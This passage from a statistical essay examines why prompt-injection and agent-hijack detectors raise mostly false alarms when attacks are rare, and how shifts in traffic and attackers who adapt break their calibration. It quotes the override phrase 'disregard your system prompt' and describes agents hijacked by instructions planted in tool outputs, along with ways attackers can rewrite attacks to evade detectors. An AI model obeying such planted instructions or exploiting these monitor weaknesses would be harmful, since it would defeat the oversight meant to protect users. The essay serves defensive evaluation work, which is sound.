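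The gap remains a serious problem for anyone trying to recover a likelihood ratio by division. When Atwell and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for percentages directly, its posteriors were typically 20 percentage points away from what its stated priors and likelihoods implied. When they asked how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true, the gap was 42 points. If the stated numbers are inconsistent, dividing the stated posterior odds by the stated prior odds won't give the model's stated likelihood ratio. Atwell and colleagues treat the answers as behaviour and don't assume they reflect an internal belief. None of their tasks involved detecting attacks.

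Other researchers infer a model's prior without prompting the model to state it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, had GPT-4 draw a conclusion from some data, generated new data from that conclusion, and repeated the process. After enough rounds, the conclusions should follow the model's prior regardless of the starting data. The priors they found for everyday quantities and for cause and effect resembled people's. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) infers the prior that would explain a model's outputs, and tests this on artificial data and a benchmark of social bias. Neither method has been shown to supply a usable divisor for an attack detector.

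An operator who has labelled examples can avoid the problem by fitting Platt scaling to the model's log-odds on a held-out set. The fitted intercept accounts for the implicit prior, whatever its value, and the operator then divides the calibrated odds by the held-out set's odds of attack. The fit holds only for the prompt that produced the scores. *Calibrate Before Use* found that changing the examples in the prompt, their order or the format changes the model's answer even to an empty input, so the operator has to recalibrate whenever the prompt changes.

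## How strong must the evidence be when attacks are very rare?

Even perfectly calibrated likelihood ratios can be too small to outweigh the odds against an attack. Suppose an operator wants at least half of all flags to be right. The posterior odds after a flag must then be at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against an attack. For an attack rate π,

$$LR \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

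which is 999 at one attack per 1,000 inputs and 999,999 at one per million. For a precision of α instead of one half, the ratio has to be α/(1−α) times as large, so a precision of 90% takes a ratio nine times as high.

The ratio for a flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. No detector can flag more than 100% of attacks, so the ratio can become very large only if the false-positive rate becomes very small:

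| Attack rate | Ratio for 50% precision | Ratio for 90% precision | Highest false-positive rate for 50% precision, if the detector flags 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 81 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 891 | 0.81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 8,991 | 0.080% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 | 0.00008% |

Catching all attacks instead of 80% would raise the ratio by only a quarter, whereas halving the false-positive rate would double it. An operator who would lose a lot by missing an attack may still have reason to act on weaker evidence, but most alarms will then be false.

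### One exact score or all flags?

Precision depends on the likelihood ratio for all inputs that score at or above the threshold. The prior-shift correction uses the likelihood ratio for one score, which can be much lower.

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh) illustrates the difference with a blood-sugar test for diabetes. In its invented population, fasting blood sugar averages 89.7 mg/dL in healthy people and 99.7 in people with diabetes. A reading of exactly 98 is 2.68 times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone healthy. A reading of 98 or more is 12 times as likely, because 60% of people with diabetes have one and only 5% of healthy people do. If 10% of the population has diabetes, the chance of having it is 57% for a person with a reading of at least 98 and 23% for a person with a reading of exactly 98.

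Both ratios are slopes on the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The ratio at an exact score is the slope of the curve at the point for that score, and the ratio for all flags is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point. According to Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, medical authors have been confusing the two for decades.

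The ratio for all flags is also the average of the exact-score ratios over the benign inputs that the detector flags. If higher scores are stronger evidence, this average is higher than the ratio at the threshold. An operator who sets the threshold so that half of the flags are right will therefore flag some inputs that are probably benign. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, an operator who wants to flag only inputs with at least an even chance of being attacks has to set the threshold where the exact-score ratio is 999. More than half of the flags will then be right, but the detector will miss more attacks.

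The ratio for all flags is easier to measure than the ratio for an exact score, because a developer needs only the share of attacks and the share of benign inputs that score above the threshold. For an exact score, the developer needs enough examples of both classes in a narrow range around it, or a fitted curve to estimate the ratio where examples are sparse.

### Axelsson's limit on false alarms

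Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how low an intrusion detector's false alarm rate must be for the detector to be useful. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur per day, and each leaves traces in ten records. If the detector examines the records in groups of ten, it judges 100,000 groups a day, of which two are intrusions. The attack rate is therefore one in 50,000, and the likelihood ratio must be about 50,000 for half of the alarms to be real intrusions.

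If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, at most 2% of its alarms are real, and the site's only security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson expected the officer to respond by ignoring all alarms, including the real ones.

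He acknowledged that the intrusion rates were guesses. The limit also depends on what counts as one input. If the detector judged single records and each intrusion showed up in only one of them, the attack rate would be one in 500,000 and the limit would be ten times stricter. Similarly, a prompt injection detector that checks a long document paragraph by paragraph has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that scores the whole document once.

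In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could meet the limit while catching at least half of all intrusions. A longer version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the limit with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, so at his assumed attack rate between about one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would have been real. These included both detectors in the comparison that model normal behaviour and look for departures from it. Three others came close to the limit, including the best entry in a large evaluation for the US military. Axelsson was unsure how far those results would apply to real networks, partly because the military evaluation used simulated traffic.

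Nobody had studied how many false alarms people will tolerate in computer security, so he also reviewed research on alarms in power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people won't tolerate even 50% false alarms. By that standard, a ratio of 50,000 would be too low for his site.

### Recalibration cannot raise the ratio

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same bound to tools that help US judges decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. In most jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time.

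Pollanen measured the ratio for COMPAS, a widely used tool, using public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had flagged 39.6% of those who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Its precision was 47% because 17.3% of this group were re-arrested under a broader definition of violence. At a re-arrest rate of 3%, the same ratio gives a precision of 12%, or more than eight people detained for each one who would have been arrested for violence.

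Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios of about 2 to 6. For tools other than COMPAS, this is mostly an inference from their AUROCs, which tend to be between 0.64 and 0.70. The inference is only a rule of thumb, because AUROC doesn't determine the ratio at a threshold. If a detector scored 10% of attacks above every benign input and scored all other inputs at random, its AUROC would be only 0.55. With a threshold just above the highest benign score, its ratio would be infinite, but it would miss 90% of attacks. Pollanen accepts that a stricter cut-off could get some risk tools past 50% precision, but they would then flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

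Pollanen proves that better calibration can't help. Let S be the score and f any function that always rises with the score. Then S is at least t exactly when f(S) is at least f(t), so a threshold of f(t) on the new scores flags the same people as a threshold of t on the old ones. The true- and false-positive rates, and therefore their ratio, stay the same, as they do under the prior-shift correction. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are also functions of this kind. Isotonic regression can give several scores the same value, which removes some thresholds but doesn't create any better ones.

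To get a higher ratio, an operator has to raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or find a detector that separates the classes better. How well a detector separates them also depends on the benign cases. Pollanen shows this with an invented tool that counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests, in two groups with the same 3% rate of violence. The police watch the second group more closely. Among people who would not commit a violent offence, each marker is present in 15% of the first group and 35% of the second. The false-positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, so the ratio is 57 in the first and 4.2 in the second, and the precision is 64% and 11%.

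### A prompt-injection detector with a ratio of 75

Benign prompts can also carry the markers of an attack. Such prompts are called hard negatives, and Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench partly to find out how often detectors flag them. The benchmark has 40,479 distinct prompts. It includes an ordinary test set, attacks disguised with swapped or invisible characters, prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, prompts in unusual formats, and 1,472 hard negatives. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, three of which they had trained themselves. DeBERTa-v3, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task, did best on the ordinary test set.

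DeBERTa has a likelihood ratio of about 75, so its precision falls from 89.3% with nine benign prompts per attack to 7.0% with 999. With 99 benign prompts per attack, the posterior odds that a flag is right are 75/99, which gives a precision of 43%, the figure Shire and Kim report. For half of its flags to be right at one attack per 1,000 prompts, DeBERTa would have to raise about one-thirteenth as many false alarms without missing any more attacks.

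The ratio of 75 is uncertain. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 1.24% of about 1,850 benign prompts, or roughly 23. The 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from 0.70% to 1.62%. Since DeBERTa catches about 99% of the attacks in the same test, its ratio could be from about 60 to 140, and its precision at one attack per 1,000 prompts could be from about 6% to 12%.

Hard negatives lower the ratio much further. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections of prompts, choosing them by topic, such as security or system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). DeBERTa flagged 31% of these, so if all benign prompts in the traffic resembled them, a flag would have a ratio of only about 3. DeBERTa also flagged 48% of the 600 hard negatives that Shire and Kim had written to be difficult.

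Shire and Kim warn that these rates do not predict the false-positive rate in deployment, which depends on how common such prompts are. But even if only 1% of benign traffic resembled the 872 prompts and DeBERTa flagged no other benign traffic, its false-positive rate would be 0.31%, which would limit the ratio to about 315, well short of 999.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because many false alarms have very high scores. In one of DeBERTa's five training runs, about a third of the hard negatives scored 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tested thresholds in steps across the whole range. At every threshold that kept F1 on the ordinary test at or above 0.95, DeBERTa flagged at least 23% of the 872 prompts on average. Temperature scaling halved DeBERTa's calibration error, but the model flagged exactly as many hard negatives as before. Pollanen's proof implies this result for a threshold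 of 0.5, because temperature scaling doesn't move scores from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Shire and Kim also trained a simpler detector, which gives some idea of the cause. It is a logistic regression on word counts, in which words such as "disregard", "internal" and "instructions" count heavily towards an attack. It gave a score of 0.72 to a prompt that only asks why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Shire and Kim suspect that DeBERTa relies on similar cues but have not shown it.

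They also added 419 hard negatives to the training data. DeBERTa then flagged only 0.1% of the 600 prompts they had written, but still flagged 31% of the prompts from public collections. The added examples resembled the 600 prompts, so a developer who tested only on those 600 would have thought the problem was solved.

### How many benign inputs does an extreme ratio need?

Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign inputs. Its true false-positive rate may still be above zero, so the test doesn't establish that the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate is infinite. If the true false-positive rate is q, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign inputs is (1−q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs, and the ratio could be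 as low as 0.8/0.003, or about 267.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients had a certain reaction, the trial still can't rule out that one patient in 1,000 will have it.

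A likelihood ratio of a million at 80% detection requires a false-positive rate of at most 0.8 per million. To support that claim by the rule of three, a developer needs 3/0.0000008, or 3.75 million, benign inputs with no false alarms. When attacks are very rare, the developer can run the detector on ordinary traffic and check by hand only the inputs it flags, because an input it doesn't flag can't be a false alarm.

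Speaker recognition researchers faced this problem in 2010, when the US standards institute NIST changed the main measure in its regular evaluations. The new measure assumed that one comparison in 1,000 involves the same speaker, while the old one was equivalent to assuming about one in eleven. Good decisions now depended on likelihood ratios near 999 instead of 10. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) reports that participants did not know at first how to calibrate their systems for this, and that NIST underestimated how many test comparisons it needed.

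Brümmer and de Villiers's toolkit, a set of programs for calibrating and testing such systems, uses George Doddington's rule of thumb that an error rate is reliable only if it is based on at least 30 errors. A test therefore needs at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold of interest. With 30 errors, the standard error is about 18% of the estimated rate. Brümmer and de Villiers apply the rule to the calibration data as well as the test data, and the toolkit marks the parts of its plots that are based on fewer errors. Even at a ratio of about 75, DeBERTa has only about 23 false alarms, too few to meet the rule.

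If a detector catches 80% of attacks and the likelihood ratio is a million, it would take 37.5 million benign inputs to see 30 false alarms. Far fewer attacks are needed, since 150 are enough for 30 misses. Benign examples are easier to get in speaker recognition, because any two recordings of different people make one benign comparison. A thousand people with one recording each give 499,500 comparisons. Developers of prompt-injection detectors can't multiply their benign inputs by pairing them this way.

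Doddington's rule and the rule of three both assume independent examples. The benign prompts in PIDS-Bench's ordinary test set are paraphrases written by a language model, and some share the same original prompt. Ten versions of one harmless question are less informative than ten different questions, so the uncertainty is probably larger than these rules imply.

### Extrapolation and capped ratios

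Detectors nevertheless often output extreme ratios. If a detector was trained at 1:1, a score of 0.999999 implies a likelihood ratio of about a million. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa on about 12,700 benign prompts, too few to show that something happens in only one benign prompt per million. A ratio that large is an extrapolation that depends on how the fitted function continues beyond the scores where the training data contain examples of both classes.

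Morrison and Poh show in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* how much the choice of function matters. They take two classes of ten examples each, with average scores of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 in each class. Fitting a normal curve to each class gives a ratio of about 22,000 for a score of 5. A Bayesian calculation that allows for uncertainty in the curves gives a ratio below 100. We can't tell from the 20 examples which ratio is closer to the truth, because a score of 5 is four standard deviations above even the higher average.

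Some forensic scientists therefore cap the ratios they report. Vergeer and colleagues proposed a way to set the cap in a 2016 article on when to stop extrapolating, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module computes it. The method adds one misleading result to the test data, such as a benign input with a very high ratio. The cap is the highest ratio for which decisions based on the detector would still be better than decisions made without it. The software replaces any higher ratio with the cap.

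The calculation is simple if no benign input in the test reached the ratio in question. Let T be that ratio, n the number of benign inputs and r the share of attacks with a ratio of at least T. An operator who flags only inputs with a ratio of at least T is in effect treating a false-positive rate of 1% as being as harmful as a miss rate of T%. Without the detector, the operator would flag nothing and miss every attack, a loss of 1 on this scale. With the detector and one added false alarm, the loss is

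$$\frac{T}{n+1} + (1-r)$$

which is below 1 only if T is less than r(n+1). The cap is therefore roughly the number of benign test inputs times the share of attacks that the detector still catches. With 1,000 benign inputs and 80% detection, it is about 800.

This standard is more lenient than the rule of three or Doddington's rule. The table shows how many benign inputs each requires at 80% detection.

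| Standard | For a ratio of 999 | For a ratio of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Vergeer and colleagues' cap, no false alarms | 1,250 | 1.25 million |
| Rule of three, no false alarms | 3,750 | 3.75 million |
| Doddington's rule, 30 false alarms | 37,500 | 37.5 million |

The number of attacks in the test also limits how low the ratio can go. A detector tested on 200 attacks can't support a ratio much below 1/200, however close to zero its score is.

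Morrison and Poh also describe methods that pull all likelihood ratios towards 1 instead of cutting them off at a limit. One method adds a few artificial examples of both classes, spread evenly over the range of scores, before fitting a logistic regression. This makes the fitted line less steep, but the effect shrinks as real data accumulate. Morrison and Poh suggest that forensic statisticians could agree on such methods even if they disagree about whether a likelihood ratio is an estimate or a judgement.

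A cap on the likelihood ratio can leave a detector unable to raise a credible alarm by itself. With 1,850 benign test inputs and 80% detection, the cap is about 1,500. At one attack per million inputs, even an input at the cap has only a 0.15% chance of being an attack. Two detectors with likelihood ratios of 1,000 would together reach a million if they were independent within each class. But to check this directly, the developer would have to show that both wrongly flag the same input only about once per million benign inputs, which again takes millions of benign inputs.

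## What if deployed attacks and ordinary traffic differ from the training examples?

A likelihood ratio measured on millions of inputs holds only for similar inputs. If attackers switch to another kind of attack, or a company lets its assistant read a new kind of document, the ratio can change even if the detector doesn't. Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because a test that works well in a hospital may work differently in a family doctor's practice.

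### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors call a test's true-positive rate its sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, or one minus the false-positive rate. For a long time most doctors treated both as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, still tells readers to consider them "inherently stable" and mentions exceptions only in parentheses. If sensitivity and specificity were stable, the likelihood ratio would be too, and a doctor would only need to adjust for how common the disease is.

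In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study can misjudge a test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people, which became known as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases lie on a continuum such as blood sugar level, and that tests most often misclassify people near the cut-off. Where a disease is rarer, more of the sick people tend to be mild cases near the cut-off, and more of the healthy people are far from it, so sensitivity usually falls and specificity rises. In one simulation, changing only the average of the underlying trait changed the likelihood ratios tenfold.

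*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) reports a significant effect of prevalence in eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no systematic pattern.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, compared cervical smear results between French women who had come for routine screening and those who had been sent to a clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. Every woman also had an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal, to establish whether she had cancer or precancerous changes.

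| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with the disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive smear | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, when pathologists did not know the patient's history | 9.0 | 3.9 |

Suppose a doctor measured the ratio at the clinic and then corrected only for the lower prevalence in screening. The doctor would estimate a 12% chance that a woman with a positive smear had the disease, when the true chance was 41%.

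The last row shows that part of the gap arose because pathologists knew each woman's history in routine work. A pathologist who knows about an earlier abnormality may be quicker to call a smear positive. The gap narrowed when they read the slides without knowing the history. Once Elie and Coste also accounted for age and the result of a test for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer, the setting no longer had a detectable effect on the ratios.

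In this study the ratio was higher where the disease was rarer, so the correction gave too low a probability. It can also give too high a probability. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that researchers evaluate on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which gives a ratio of 32. Among a family doctor's patients with coughs and sore throats, they are 72% and 92%, which gives a ratio of 9. If 10% of these patients have a bacterial infection, the chance of infection after a positive test is 78% using the first ratio and 50% using the second. A detector trained on blatant attacks and small talk has also been given groups that are easy to tell apart, so its ratios are likely to be too high in deployment.

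The mix of cases can change even when the prevalence hardly does. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) had the same pathologists look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. A genetic test found the bacterium in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans. The pathologists detected 96% of these infections in the Portuguese samples but only 66% in the Mozambican ones, probably because more of the Mozambican infections were mild. Among the infections the pathologists found, 21% were mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. An operator who monitored only the attack rate would miss a change like this.

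### Changes that cancel

A change in sensitivity or specificity matters to the correction only if it changes the likelihood ratio. Elie and Coste follow earlier authors in calling a change that alters the ratio a spectrum bias and one that doesn't a spectrum effect. In their data, age affected how often the routine reading was right, but age had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios after they accounted for the setting and the HPV test.

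For a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, however, the changes can't cancel completely. Suppose the detector that flags 90% of attacks and 5% of benign inputs flags 72% and 4% on a new kind of traffic. The ratio for a flagged input is still 18, but the ratio for an unflagged input rises from 0.105 to 0.28/0.96, or 0.29, so an unflagged input is almost three times as likely as before to be an attack. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, that risk is still only about 0.03%, so the increase matters mainly to an operator who adds up scores to estimate the number of attacks.

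### Each class is a mixture of kinds

Mild and severe infections are two kinds within one class, like encoded and plain-language attacks. A change in the mix of either attacks or benign inputs can change the likelihood ratio, even if each kind looks exactly as it did in training. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* calls this source component shift and suggests it may be the most common way training and deployment data differ. One of its examples is the traffic on a university's network, which varies over the year as different groups of students come and go.

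A classifier's true- and false-positive rates may not stay the same when class proportions change. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that one can't expect them to if the classes contain subclasses that grow or shrink at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the rates often do stay the same when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. But they conceded the point about subclasses and gave an example from their own field, mobile phone fraud detection. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters have subgroups too. If a promotion brings in mostly teenagers, the false-positive rate may change even though no teenager behaves differently.

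A developer who knows the old and new mixtures can correct for the change. Let wᵢ be the share of attacks that are of kind i in training and wᵢ′ the share in deployment, and let vⱼ and vⱼ′ be the corresponding shares of benign kinds. If each kind keeps its own distribution, the frequency of an input x among deployed attacks is the sum over kinds of wᵢ′ P(x | kind i). Writing wᵢ′ as wᵢ × (wᵢ′/wᵢ), doing the same for the benign inputs, and dividing gives

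$$LR_{\text{dep}}(x) = LR_{\text{train}}(x) \times \frac{\sum_i P_{\text{train}}(\text{kind } i \mid x, \text{attack})\; w_i'/w_i}{\sum_j P_{\text{train}}(\text{kind } j \mid x, \text{benign})\; v_j'/v_j}$$

The numerator is an average of how much each kind of attack has grown or shrunk, with each kind weighted by how likely x is to belong to it if x is an attack. The denominator is the same average for benign inputs.

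For example, an input might have a training ratio of 99 and, if benign, a 90% chance of being a hard negative. Hard negatives might make up 10% of benign training examples but 40% of benign traffic, with the mix of attacks unchanged. The denominator is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0.6/0.9), or 3.67, so the ratio falls from 99 to 27. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the probability is 2.6% instead of 9.0%. If hard negatives made up only 1% of benign traffic, the denominator would be 0.2, the ratio 495 and the probability 33%.

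Developers who can label the kinds of attack and ordinary traffic can get the same result more easily. They train a classifier with one class for each kind, apply Saerens and colleagues' multiclass formula, and add up the probabilities of the attack kinds. The change in mixture is then an ordinary label shift among these smaller classes.

Neither method can deal with a kind of attack or ordinary traffic that never occurred in training, because there are no examples of it to reweight. *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) studies the harder problem of making predictions when the shares of different sources keep changing and the number of sources is unknown, but its method still has to assume that every source appears in the training data.

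### Hard negatives among agent runs

The mix of benign inputs can matter as much as the attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured this for their detectors of hijacked agents, including the logistic regression that had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate.

Abbasi and colleagues trained the regression on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent runs involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In a hijacked run, the agent follows an attacker's instructions contained in a tool's output, such as an email it has opened. The regression uses which tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked runs in training, and it caught 77.1% in the test.

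The classifier wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its overall false-positive rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each kind of run is. The table applies this to several mixtures at the same 2% attack rate.

| Share of harmless runs that are hard negatives | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
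|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 6.5 | 11.7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 5.3 | 9.8% |
| 27% (the test set) | 19.1% | 4.0 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 25.3% | 3.1 | 5.9% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 2.0 | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold even though the attack rate is the same in every row. If the mixture were fixed at the test set's, the attack rate would have to vary from 1.0% to 3.2% to produce the same spread. An operator who knows the exact attack rate but doesn't know how many hard negatives to expect is therefore not much better off than one who knows the mixture but can only place the attack rate between 1% and 3%. The gap can be even wider for prompt detectors, since the best one in PIDS-Bench flagged about 1% of ordinary benign prompts and 31% of hard negatives from public collections.

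Failed attacks are a third kind of harmless run. An agent that reads an attacker's instructions and ignores them hasn't been hijacked, so Abbasi and colleagues counted such runs as negatives in training. The regression flagged 21.8% of them in the test. When attackers try more often, hijacked runs become more common and failed attempts make up a larger share of the negatives. The label-shift assumption then fails, even if every attempt looks the same as before.

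Some of the other detectors scored far better on AgentDrift. A classifier that read the full text of each run had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless test runs. But it had mostly learned patterns in the text produced by the program that generated AgentDrift, so its excellent likelihood ratios there were worthless elsewhere. The token "2026", for example, occurred in 74% of the benign training runs, 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives.

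### Unfamiliar tools and a second benchmark

A company that deploys an agent will usually give it tools that the detector's developers never saw. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of some or all of the tools in the test runs. Besides the logistic regression, they tested a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls and a simpler regression that ignores tool names.

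| | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Regression with tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Regression without tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The best detector became the worst. The order had already begun to reverse when about half of the tools were unfamiliar.

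The false alarms come from inputs unlike the training examples. The regression adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of any run with no familiar tools. When the team held out all the tools of one domain, this amount was between 1.65 and 1.90 above the training average, which multiplies the odds of an attack by five to seven. This error has the same effect as a wrong prior, so an operator who knew its size could subtract it. In the neural network, unfamiliar tools raised the log-odds of harmless runs by 6.5 on average, more than the 3.9 subtracted by the prior-shift correction from 1:1 to a 2% attack rate.

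Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed the network's false alarms. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, whatever share of the tools was unfamiliar, though its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. Another detector also did worse on unfamiliar domains, even though it converts the text of each step into numbers with a general-purpose language encoder and so handles new tool names like any other text. When the team held each of five domains out of training, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of them. In the other two it missed more attacks, catching only 35% and 62%, so no single constant could correct the errors in all five.

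Abbasi and colleagues reset the threshold for each held-out domain using 200 unlabelled runs, choosing the value that gave the same share of alerts as in the original test. The regression's false-positive rate, which had risen to between 50% and 72%, fell to between 22% and 31% on average. But when the team calculated results for a 2% attack rate, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of the hijacked runs. An operator can use unlabelled runs to find out how many alerts a threshold will produce, but resetting the threshold can't make the detector rank hijacked runs above harmless ones.

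The team also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, using recorded runs of five commercial language models. Every detector ranked the runs no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the benign ones. Its flag had multiplied the odds of an attack by four on AgentDrift but left them almost unchanged on AgentDojo, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be about 2%. Detectors of the same designs reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when the team trained them on other AgentDojo runs, so it was possible to tell hijacked runs from benign ones on this benchmark.

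One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer, but its likelihood ratio didn't. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93, although it hadn't been trained on either benchmark. (Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the figure may be too high.) With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked and 3.8% of benign runs on AgentDojo, a ratio of 23, but 87.4% and 31.3% on AgentDrift, a ratio of 2.8. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because it rests on only 392 benign runs.

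These results may overstate what happens in practice. AgentDrift is synthetic, and no tool occurs in more than one of its domains, so holding out a domain is an extreme change. AgentDojo also differs from AgentDrift in so many ways, including what counts as a successful attack, that we can't tell from the study which difference broke the detectors. But an operator's traffic may also differ from a training set in several ways at once, and the operator can't detect this from a developer's published ratio. *Confidently Wrong* found a similar failure when detectors of direct prompt injections were given indirect ones.

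### Attackers who respond to the detector

Traffic can drift for many reasons, but attackers have a motive to make it drift. They choose how often and how to attack, and can base both choices on what the detector catches. They can often rewrite an attack so that it scores lower but keeps the same aim. If a new detector catches most encoded strings, some attackers will give up and others will switch to plain language, so the attack rate and the mixture of attacks change together. The label shift assumption then fails, because it requires the mixture of attacks to stay the same when the attack rate changes.

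Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, start with an attacker who can change only the rate. Their example is a poor intrusion detector that catches 75% of attacks and raises a false alarm on half of all harmless events. The operator wants to make as few errors as possible, and the attacker wants the operator to make as many as possible. An operator who ignores every alarm errs whenever there is an attack, so the error rate equals the attack rate π. An operator who trusts every alarm has an error rate of

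$$0.5(1-\pi) + 0.25\pi = 0.5 - 0.25\pi$$

The two are equal at π = 0.4, the rate the attacker chooses. The prior odds are then 2:3 and the alarm's likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the posterior odds after an alarm are 1, and the alarm no longer helps the operator decide.

The operator's best reply is to trust each alarm with 80% probability and otherwise ignore it. The error rate is then 40% at any attack rate, so the operator doesn't need to know the attack rate. But if there are no attacks, this operator still investigates 40% of harmless events, while one who ignored every alarm would make no errors. Cárdenas and Baras acknowledge that planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. However, the 40% guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as the detector's true- and false-positive rates stay the same.

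That condition fails once attackers can also change what an attack looks like. Cárdenas and Baras give the example of a wireless network whose devices should each wait a random time before sending. A selfish device waits less. The protocol specifies how long honest devices wait, but a developer can't learn the selfish pattern from examples, because the device can change it after training. The developer instead assumes a minimum level of selfishness and designs the detector for the hardest pattern to detect at that level. The denominator of the likelihood ratio still comes from data, but the numerator is calculated from what a clever opponent would do.

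In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio model attackers who have their own aims. The defender faces an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user, who produces each pattern of behaviour v with a known probability P_N(v). The attacker picks a pattern and collects its reward R(v), but loses c_d if the defender flags it. The defender gains c_d by catching an attacker and loses c_fa by flagging a normal user. They then work out the Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

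In equilibrium, attackers imitate normal users, but only among the more rewarding patterns. For every pattern that the defender flags some of the time but not always, the probability that an attacker chooses it is

$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{c_{\text{fa}}}{c_d} \times P_N(v)$$

Dividing by P_N(v) gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the prior odds p/(1−p) gives the posterior odds:

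$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{c_{\text{fa}}}{c_d}$$

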